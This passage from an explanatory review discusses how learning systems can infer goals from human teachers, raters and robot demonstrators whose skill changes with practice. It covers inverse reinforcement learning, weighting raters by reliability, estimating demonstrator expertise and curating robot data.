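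People's regret fell with practice, and by the end it averaged about 15% of what they could have earned with the best fixed bid. But over the second half of the session, people with the most valuable clicks lost less than 6%, while people with the least valuable clicks lost more than half. Nisan and Noti suggest that the latter group kept bidding too much because they were frustrated that sensible bids won them only the worst advertising positions.

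Overall, the no-regret method was at least as accurate as the equilibrium methods, even though people never settled on stable bids. All the methods made large errors for people whose clicks were worth little. A bidder who keeps overbidding looks like someone who values clicks highly, so in this case mistakes still looked like preferences even after practice.

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, got better results by assuming only that people are more likely to behave in ways that lead to less regret. Their method considers every possible value and averages them, giving each this weight:

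weight = exp(−λ × the regret the person would have if this were the true value)

The parameter λ measures how strongly people avoid regret. In one two-player game, the true value of a payoff was 10. The older method estimated it as 13, the value that would have given the player the least regret. Regret was only slightly higher for payoffs below 13 but much higher for those above it, so the weighted average was lower, at 10.2.

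In the auctions, the typical error fell from 6.3 coins to 4.2 under one payment rule and from 8.0 to 5.1 under another. The new method did better whether or not the researchers discarded the early learning phase. This is good evidence that a method can infer something about real people who are still learning. But this one had to find only one number per person, and people could see their earnings after every auction. Someone teaching a robot to tidy a kitchen has a more complicated goal and gets much less feedback.

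### Rewards from successive improvements

Another group of methods compares someone's policy before and after it improves. Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy favours the actions that had a higher value under the old one:

P(action under the new policy) is proportional to exp(value under the old policy ÷ α)

Here α controls how much randomness remains. If this assumption holds exactly, two successive policies are enough to find a reward function with the same best policy as the true one. In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues watched a program whose score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 in one improvement. The reward function they recovered led to a policy that scored 5.68, the maximum. That is much better than the program they watched, and imitation alone can't achieve it.

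Jacq and colleagues then tried four simulated robot tasks, in which the learner saw movements but not the policies behind them. The learner outperformed the program it observed on three tasks but failed on Hopper, a task with a hopping robot. The robot often fell over early in training, and they suspect that the learner treated lying on the ground as rewarding.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, note that people don't improve steadily. Their method assumes that each change in policy points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Performance can still get worse, for example if the step is too large. The method looks for the reward function that makes this sum as small as possible:

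sum over all steps of (actual change in policy − step size × direction favoured by the reward)²

It recovered a good reward function for Hopper, and in a grid world it also worked with programs that learned in other ways. But the researchers had to list in advance the features that might matter, such as how far the robot had moved, and assume that the reward was a weighted sum of them.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, removed this restriction by using a neural network for the reward. To estimate a policy that keeps changing, they grouped 15 neighbouring attempts and treated them as coming from one policy. Larger groups contain more data but mix policies that differ more. On a seven-by-seven grid, a policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, about the same as the original program's 57.5.

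That experiment used 5,000 attempts, although a rough pattern appeared after 750. It also assumed that the learner knew the program's learning rule and step size. All three papers studied programs, whereas the people in the robot-teaching experiments gave at most a few hundred demonstrations each. People may also change suddenly, which would make their attempts harder to group. For example, a Waterloo student who discovered she could guide Pepper's upper arm might have changed her whole technique at once.

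### Learning a task or learning to teach it

The people in these models are learning how to get what they want from a task, which describes some changes in teachers quite well. The Waterloo students could see how many paper clips were left on the board and adjust their movements, much as the beginner in the fruit example adjusts her choice.

A learning system that assumes people are getting better at the task itself may misinterpret improvements in their teaching. In the maze experiment by Sakr and colleagues, people learned to start their demonstrations from the corners because that helped the robot. The system might conclude that they liked corners. Similarly, if guidance teaches someone to grip a block the same way every time, the system might infer that other grips are bad.

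These methods also assume that what the person wants stays the same. If someone tries several genres of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best, the model by Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that she liked thrillers best all along and only had to find out. That assumption may hold for films, but it doesn't fit raters who relax a rule because the chatbot keeps breaking it.

Raters also lack the kind of feedback in the fruit example, where a person picks an action, gets an apple or a banana, and reacts to it. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers usually just sees the next pair. If she never learns whether her choice was good, a later change in her choices can't reveal how she felt about the result.

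Researchers could adapt these methods by treating the learner's performance as the result that the teacher is trying to improve. If she demonstrates how to open a drawer, sees the robot slam it, and then demonstrates the movement more slowly, the change suggests that she dislikes the slamming. To infer this, the learner would need a record of what she saw and a model of how people adapt their teaching. Researchers could test such a model by assigning people a goal, as in the auction experiments, and checking whether the learner correctly infers it as they practise.

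### Acting and showing

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may also behave differently from the start. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to cross a grid where orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away points. The participants knew which colours were safe. Half earned points only by reaching the goal. The others also earned points if another person, after watching them, did well on a different grid.

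People who were doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating it went out of their way to walk on safe colours, and sometimes went back and forth over them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, versus 0.10 for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method learned the point values better from the demonstrators' routes, even though it assumed they were simply doing the task.

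Ho and colleagues model this by assuming that the person imagines what an observer would conclude:

P(route, when showing) is proportional to P(observer infers the true reward after seeing the route)^α

A teacher with a larger α takes more care to choose informative routes. A teacher who starts by just doing the task and later begins to demonstrate it would change her routes without changing her goal or getting better at the task.

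Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just acting or to mistake someone who is just acting for a teacher. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts by assigning equal probability to yes and no. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just acting uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both use the pavement.

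The robot sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes she is not trying to teach it anything, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. A robot that makes the first assumption about someone who is teaching will be too cautious, but it will still favour the right answer. A robot that makes the second assumption about someone who is not teaching may be certain of something false.

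Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes that people are just acting, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching. They prove that the following order holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal:

teaching person with pedagogic robot ≥ teaching person with literal robot ≥ acting person with literal robot ≥ acting person with pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. First, the pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to a person who is teaching, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. Second, a person who is teaching does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who is just acting, because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to that robot. Third, the literal robot responds in the best possible way to a person who is just acting, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result either.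 Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than assuming that someone is teaching when she is just acting.

They then tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference could be due to chance. This may be partly because the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

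Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. For example, a model may underestimate how often people take an action that makes sense for only one goal. This makes its predictions worse, but the action still reveals the goal whenever it happens. Researchers who model how teachers change should therefore check whether their model recovers people's goals, not only whether it predicts what they do next.

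The literal assumption seems safer for a learner that doesn't know how experienced its teacher is. But the proof assumes that people help a literal robot at least as much when they try to teach as when they don't, which may not be true of beginners. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, people gave more examples once they could see their learner's guesses, but learners that couldn't take shape into account became less accurate.

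## Whether practised teachers' feedback should count for more

A practised rater accepts a chatbot's answer, and three beginners reject it. If the practised rater is right 80% of the time and each beginner is right 60% of the time, the answer is slightly more likely to be good than bad, although a majority vote would reject it. If a fourth beginner also rejects it, the answer is more likely to be bad than good.

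This is the basic argument for giving practised teachers more weight. It depends on their being more reliable, which practice doesn't guarantee.

### What a label is worth

Suppose several raters answer a yes-or-no question. They make their mistakes independently, each is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from a rater with reliability p multiplies the odds of "yes" by p / (1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule is to give each vote this weight and choose the answer with the larger total:

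weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Reliability | Weight | Agreeing beginners (60% reliable) needed to outvote this rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which reverses their answers. Once reversed, the answers of someone who is right 30% of the time are as useful as those of someone who is right 70% of the time.

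With one practised rater and four beginners, an equal vote is right about 75% of the time and the weighted vote 80.5%. The practised rater alone would be right 80% of the time, so the beginners add almost nothing to the weighted vote. Ten beginners add more, raising the weighted vote's accuracy to 83%, compared with 79% for an equal vote.

A preference model can produce such weights by itself if it has a separate beta for each rater and period:

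P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta of this rater in this period × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Under this formula, the log-odds that a rater picks the better answer equal her beta times the difference in reward. If her beta rises from 0.5 to 2 and the difference is 1, her reliability rises from 62% to 88%, and the weight of her vote rises from 0.5 to 2. During training, each label pushes the estimated difference towards the rater's choice with this strength:

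push = beta × (1 − probability the model gave to her choice)

If the model initially gives each option equal probability, a late label therefore has four times the effect of an early one, without anyone having to weight the labels by hand.

This would correct the error in the earlier example, where a rater compares recipes as a beginner and tax advice after months of practice. But it works only if she, or someone whose beta the model can already estimate, compares some of the same answers in both periods. Otherwise the comparisons determine only the product of beta and the difference in reward, not each separately. Separate betas also don't correct for a beginner who overrates long answers, because her mistakes are systematic and the formula treats mistakes as random.

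### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A company can measure a rater's reliability by mixing in items whose answers it already knows, but this takes more items than one might expect. If a rater gets 40 out of 50 right, her true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the right weight for her feedback could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3.

For many items nobody knows the answer, but the raters' agreement with each other still contains information. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

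agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If the raters make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% fit all three figures. Reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% fit equally well, so we also have to assume that the raters are usually right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a general method for patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. It estimates a table of error rates for each person, so it can distinguish someone who approves too much from someone who rejects too much. The calculation alternates between two steps:

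1. Using the current guesses about the true answers, estimate how often each person gives each response when each answer is true.
2. Using those error rates, recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.

A majority vote can supply the first guesses. After a few rounds, people who often disagree with the likely answers lose influence, which changes the likely answers. The calculation repeats until the numbers barely change. Dawid and Skene call this method "a slow but sure way" to find the best-fitting error rates.

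The method gives each person one table for the whole job. If a rater is right 60% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second, the method will estimate about 70%, which gives her early labels too much weight and her late ones too little.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) presents a method that allows for each person's accuracy to change. The method uses particle filtering, which keeps many guesses about someone's current accuracy and gives each a weight. Suppose there are only two guesses, 60% and 90%, with equal weights. If the person then gives a label that is almost certainly right, the weight of the 90% guess rises to 60%. If their next label is almost certainly wrong, it falls to 27%, because someone who is right 60% of the time is four times as likely to make a mistake as someone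 who is right 90% of the time. The method repeats this kind of update at every step and uses the results to choose whom to ask next.

Donmez and colleagues found that this method tracked people's accuracy quite well without needing known answers to check them against. It also predicted the true labels better than asking everyone about every item and taking the majority vote.

Any method of this kind has to balance speed against certainty. If it relies mostly on a rater's last 20 labels, it will detect an improvement quickly but will also count a lucky run as an improvement. Such a method may not be worth using for simple jobs, since Mou and colleagues found large drops in accuracy within a session for fewer than 1% of image labellers.

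### Robots trained on good and bad demonstrators

The arithmetic for yes-or-no votes doesn't apply directly to demonstrations. Two people can both succeed in lifting a block and still give a robot very different data. A clumsy demonstration may also show the robot a situation that a skilled one never reaches.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, asked six people to control simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced operators, two adequate and two inexperienced. In one task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, and each person gave 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained policies on demonstrations from different combinations of people. Some policies used plain behaviour cloning, and others also had a memory of recent observations.

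Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used the same data to test a method that weights people automatically. It knows who gave each demonstration but not how skilled they are. It assumes that everyone is imperfectly following the same ideal policy, and estimates this policy and each person's expertise together. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the formula is:

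P(person takes an action) = expertise × P(action under the ideal policy) + (1 − expertise) ÷ number of actions

An expertise of 1 means the person follows the ideal policy, and 0 means they act at random. For continuous movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal movement. If everyone's expertise is 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

The table shows how often the policies succeeded at the nut task.

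| Whose demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | Estimated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Adequate pair | 27.3% | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Experienced and adequate | 56.7% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 46.7% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Adequate and inexperienced | 28.7% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
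| All six | 52.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The experienced pair's data was clearly the best, but whether discarding the inexperienced pair's data helps depends on the learner. Adding it to the experienced pair's data lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 12 points and raised that of cloning with memory by about 7. The 7-point gain is uncertain because each result averages only three training runs, but adding the weaker data also helped the policies with memory in the other combinations Mandlekar and colleagues tried.

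Getting all the data from a skilled person would have been better still. Policies with memory trained on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator succeeded 84% of the time, more often than those trained on 300 demonstrations from all six people. Skill should therefore matter more to a company deciding whom to hire than to one deciding whether to delete data it already has.

Estimating expertise raised the average success rate to 66.4%, from 61.6% for cloning with memory. But it made no difference with all six people's data, where skill varied most. It helped more with the experienced pair's data alone, where there was presumably less to correct. The improvement may therefore not come mainly from trusting skilled people more.

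The estimates seem reasonable. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating, and the method ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves, without being given the ratings or the rules of chess. In a simulation with three tasks, each of three demonstrators was expert at one and acted almost at random in the others. The combined policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. But when all three were expert at every task, the combined policy scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so estimating expertise can lower performance when no demonstrator needs correcting.

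Beliaev and colleagues assume that each person's policy is fixed, so someone who improves gets one estimate for the whole period. A simple workaround would be to treat a person's first and fifth weeks as the work of two different demonstrators. Nobody in either study practised between recordings, so the results compare people with different levels of skill rather than the same people before and after practice.

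### Discounting by date

Son and colleagues weight preference labels by age. In each step of training, a label counts for:

weight = γ^(age of the label in time steps)

With γ set to 0.95, the value used for some of the language models, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps. If the data covers 100 steps and the standard hasn't changed, the weighted labels give roughly as much information as 39 steps of equally weighted ones. Losing that information can be harmless when data is plentiful. In a test where the standard stayed the same, training with discounted labels did as well as ordinary training.

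The alternative to discounting older labels is a sliding window, which weights recent labels equally and discards the rest. In a small simulation, the standard changed gradually and then stayed the same for about the last third of the data. The two methods eventually reached similar accuracy, but discounting took fewer training steps, even when the window was the ideal length.

The mathematical guarantee shows that learning from a changing standard can require many more labels. If the total amount of change stays fixed, the limit on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Under the usual guarantees for a fixed standard, it takes four times as many. These are upper limits, so the real difference could be smaller.

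Giving older labels less weight doesn't necessarily favour practised raters. If half of a company's raters left last month, its newest labels come largely from beginners, and discounting by date would give those labels the most weight. Discounting by date makes sense when the standard has changed for everyone, for example because the company has rewritten its guidelines. The relevant measure of practice is how many items the rater had already labelled when they gave each label.

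### Scoring the data instead of the person

Several recent methods for choosing robot data ignore who gave a demonstration and estimate how much it helps. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, first train a robot on all the demonstrations and watch it try the task. They then use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted for slightly more. In simplified form, a demonstration's score is:

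score = average over test runs of (outcome × how much the demonstration encouraged the robot's actions in that run)

The outcome is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the robot more likely to do what it did in successful runs.

Agia and colleagues applied this to demonstrations from the six operators that came with quality labels. Another method was better at picking the demonstrations with the highest quality labels, but robots trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. The amount of data worth keeping varied greatly by task. The robot needed only about 15% of the demonstrations to learn to lift a cube, while on the nut task removing almost any of them made it worse.

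A physical experiment shows how choosing the neatest demonstrations can go wrong. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under another container, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it there. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, and a robot trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. Filters based on quality didn't help, because the pick-and-place demonstrations varied more, so they looked worse. CUPID kept more of them, and robots trained on its selection succeeded 84–88% of the time.

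Practised teachers may well settle on one quick method, as people in other repetitive jobs do. If a company keeps only their data, it could lose the slower method that works when conditions change.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of demonstrations. Its software estimates how much progress the robot makes between two moments two seconds apart. If the robot appears to have made only half a second's worth, the segment is probably a pause, a fumble or a slow movement. The software also removes near-duplicates. On demonstrations from the six operators, deleting about 30% of the data raised the success rate by 5.4 points.

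On that data, it didn't beat a method that removes whole demonstrations, probably because the differences there were mostly between people. On a dataset that mixed a robot's own attempts with human corrections, it beat that method by about 19 points. Cutting out segments therefore seems most useful when good and bad work occur in the same recording, such as when a beginner misses a grasp and then recovers well.

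*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) scores demonstrations by how much they help a model predict a few examples of the desired behaviour. With demonstrations selected this way, a physical robot succeeded at grasping a banana 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival method. In simulation, the figures were 99.2% and 76.0%. The unwanted demonstrations in these tests were outright failures, so they were easier to identify than the difference between a practised teacher and a beginner would be.

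In another test by Lee and colleagues, every demonstration succeeded, but none involved the banana that the robot had to pick up and move. The robot did best, at 93.3%, when it learned from the half that the method rated most useful. A demonstration's value therefore depends on what the robot needs to learn next, as well as on how well someone performed it.

These methods have practical advantages over counting a teacher's hours, but CUPID needs 25 or more test runs, and the banana experiments needed ten good examples. If those examples come only from experts, the method may reject good demonstrations that experts wouldn't have given.

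### Reasons not to favour practised teachers

Time spent teaching is a poor measure of how reliable a teacher is. Four of the Waterloo students never became good at the cleaning tasks, and ten people who practised lifting blocks without guidance produced no better data afterwards. A company that gave their later demonstrations more weight would add complexity without any benefit. This is a good reason not to weight people's feedback by seniority, but not a reason to avoid weights based on tests of their work.

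Mistakes that practised raters share are a more serious problem. Suppose three raters, each right 80% of the time, learned from the same guide and always make the same mistakes. Together they are still right 80% of the time, so their combined weight should be 1.39, which four independent beginners could outvote. A formula that assumes independent mistakes gives them 4.16, so it would take 11 beginners to outvote them. Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse, because it treats the raters' agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

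Beginners also share mistakes, such as taking a longer answer for a more thorough one, so practised teachers' shared mistakes aren't a reason to trust beginners instead. A company could limit the total weight it gives to feedback from any group that trained together, and have someone outside the group check a sample of its unanimous verdicts. It could check verdicts on code by running the program.

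Beginners may also judge answers more like ordinary users do. A practised rater's experience could therefore make her worse at predicting whether users will find an answer pleasant.

But a new employee following a company's guidelines isn't a typical user either. It is better to decide whose opinion should count for each kind of question. When raters judge whether a calculation is correct, a company can give more weight to those who have proved more reliable in tests. For questions of taste, it can use a representative sample of users. If 90% of its users are occasional and 10% are heavy users, it can weight the two groups 90 to 10, regardless of how much rating experience they have.

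Weighting raters by how often they agree with others also rewards conformity. Suppose nine raters and a pharmacist check answers about medicines, and the nine regularly miss a dangerous interaction. A method that estimates the truth from agreement will count the pharmacist's warnings as mistakes and gradually come to disregard them. Raters who know how the system works may try to guess what others will choose, since that raises their score.

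Test questions with independently established answers would show that the pharmacist is right. Questions of taste have no such answers, so it would be better to report disagreement on them than to use it to calculate anyone's reliability.

Finally, early praise may have been right when the teacher gave it, because teachers judge an action against what the learner can currently do. A system that gives more weight to later criticism of the same action may reach a sensible result, but on the false assumption that the teacher has become more reliable. It might then treat her early feedback to the next untrained robot as worthless.

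The learner can avoid this by storing each reward with the version of the policy that earned it. It can then interpret praise given in March as meaning that the answer was better than the policy's usual answers in March. Labels that compare two complete answers cause less trouble, since the rater can judge the answers against each other instead of against the model's current habits. These labels can still be affected, because the rater's idea of a normal answer may change.

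### Discard, relabel, weight or train

Discarding a warm-up period is the simplest remedy, and it often loses very little. On average, a yes-or-no label adds this much to the total for the right answer:

evidence = (2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p))

By this measure, a label is worth 0.83 from a rater who is right 80% of the time and 0.08, about a tenth as much, from one who is right 60% of the time. If a rater gives 1,000 labels and improves from 60% to 80% after the first 100, discarding those 100 loses only about 1% of the evidence. But if she starts at 75% and takes 600 labels to reach 80%, her early labels are each worth about two-thirds as much as her late ones, and discarding them loses half the evidence.

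How long a warm-up should be depends on the job. In one study, labelling speed settled after about 25 tweets, while Sakr and colleagues suggested up to six practice trials for people who were slow to adapt to guiding a robot's arm. A company could plot reliability against the number of items completed and discard only the work done before the curve levels off. Discarding is riskier for demonstrations because, as the nut task shows, even inexperienced people's data can help some learners.

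Relabelling takes more work than weighting or discarding, but it is the best choice when the rater's standard has changed. Giving her early labels less weight would still let a rule she no longer accepts influence the system, and discarding them would leave gaps if she saw some topics only early on. She can start by relabelling a random 100 of her first 600 items. If she changes only three, the rest can probably stay. If she changes 30, mostly in the same direction, the company should look at why before asking her to continue.

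Weighting feedback by each person's measured reliability makes sense when people differ a lot, their mistakes are fairly independent, and there are enough questions with known answers to measure reliability. It uses all the data and doesn't require anyone to redo their work. With only a few checks per person, the weights will be noisy. The company could then move each person's estimate part of the way towards the average for people with similar experience, so that one lucky week doesn't give someone too much influence.

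None of these remedies helps much if all the data is poor. In the block-lifting experiment, people still produced poor data after unguided practice, so weighting early and late attempts differently was unlikely to make it good teaching material. People who had guided training produced much better data. For data that a company has yet to collect, training people is therefore more promising than reweighting their feedback, at least where researchers know what good teaching looks like. Training also makes people's mistakes more alike, so the company should keep some raters who trained separately.

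A company could also combine these remedies by training new teachers, discarding their practice items, testing them regularly and relabelling a sample whenever the guidelines change. I know of no experiment that has compared all four on the same teachers.

### A robot that chooses whom to imitate

The Waterloo researchers suggest that a robot could judge its teachers itself. In a home with several people, it would look for the habits that distinguished the strongest students, such as guiding the arm with both hands, and imitate the people who had them. Touch-sensitive skin could detect where people hold the robot, a camera could estimate where they look, and the robot's joint positions would show how much of a table it had covered.

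The researchers have proposed this robot but haven't built it. The signs come from one small group of students and might not apply to a different arm or task. A more direct method would be for the robot to train a separate policy on each person's demonstrations and test the results, as Sakr and colleagues did in simulation with button-pressing.

More than half of the students started out weaker and then improved, so a robot that chose its teachers after the first session might have ignored them just before they became useful. It would need to keep giving weaker teachers an occasional turn, and to update its estimates of each teacher's skill, as Donmez and colleagues do for labellers.

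The robot also wouldn't have to learn everything from one person. The method from Beliaev and colleagues can estimate a demonstrator's expertise separately for different situations, and they give the example of one person who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming. But skill at moving the robot's arm doesn't determine how a household wants things done. If a teenager gives the best demonstrations but the kitchen belongs to a grandmother with stiff hands, the robot could learn the movements from the teenager and ask the grandmother where the plates go.
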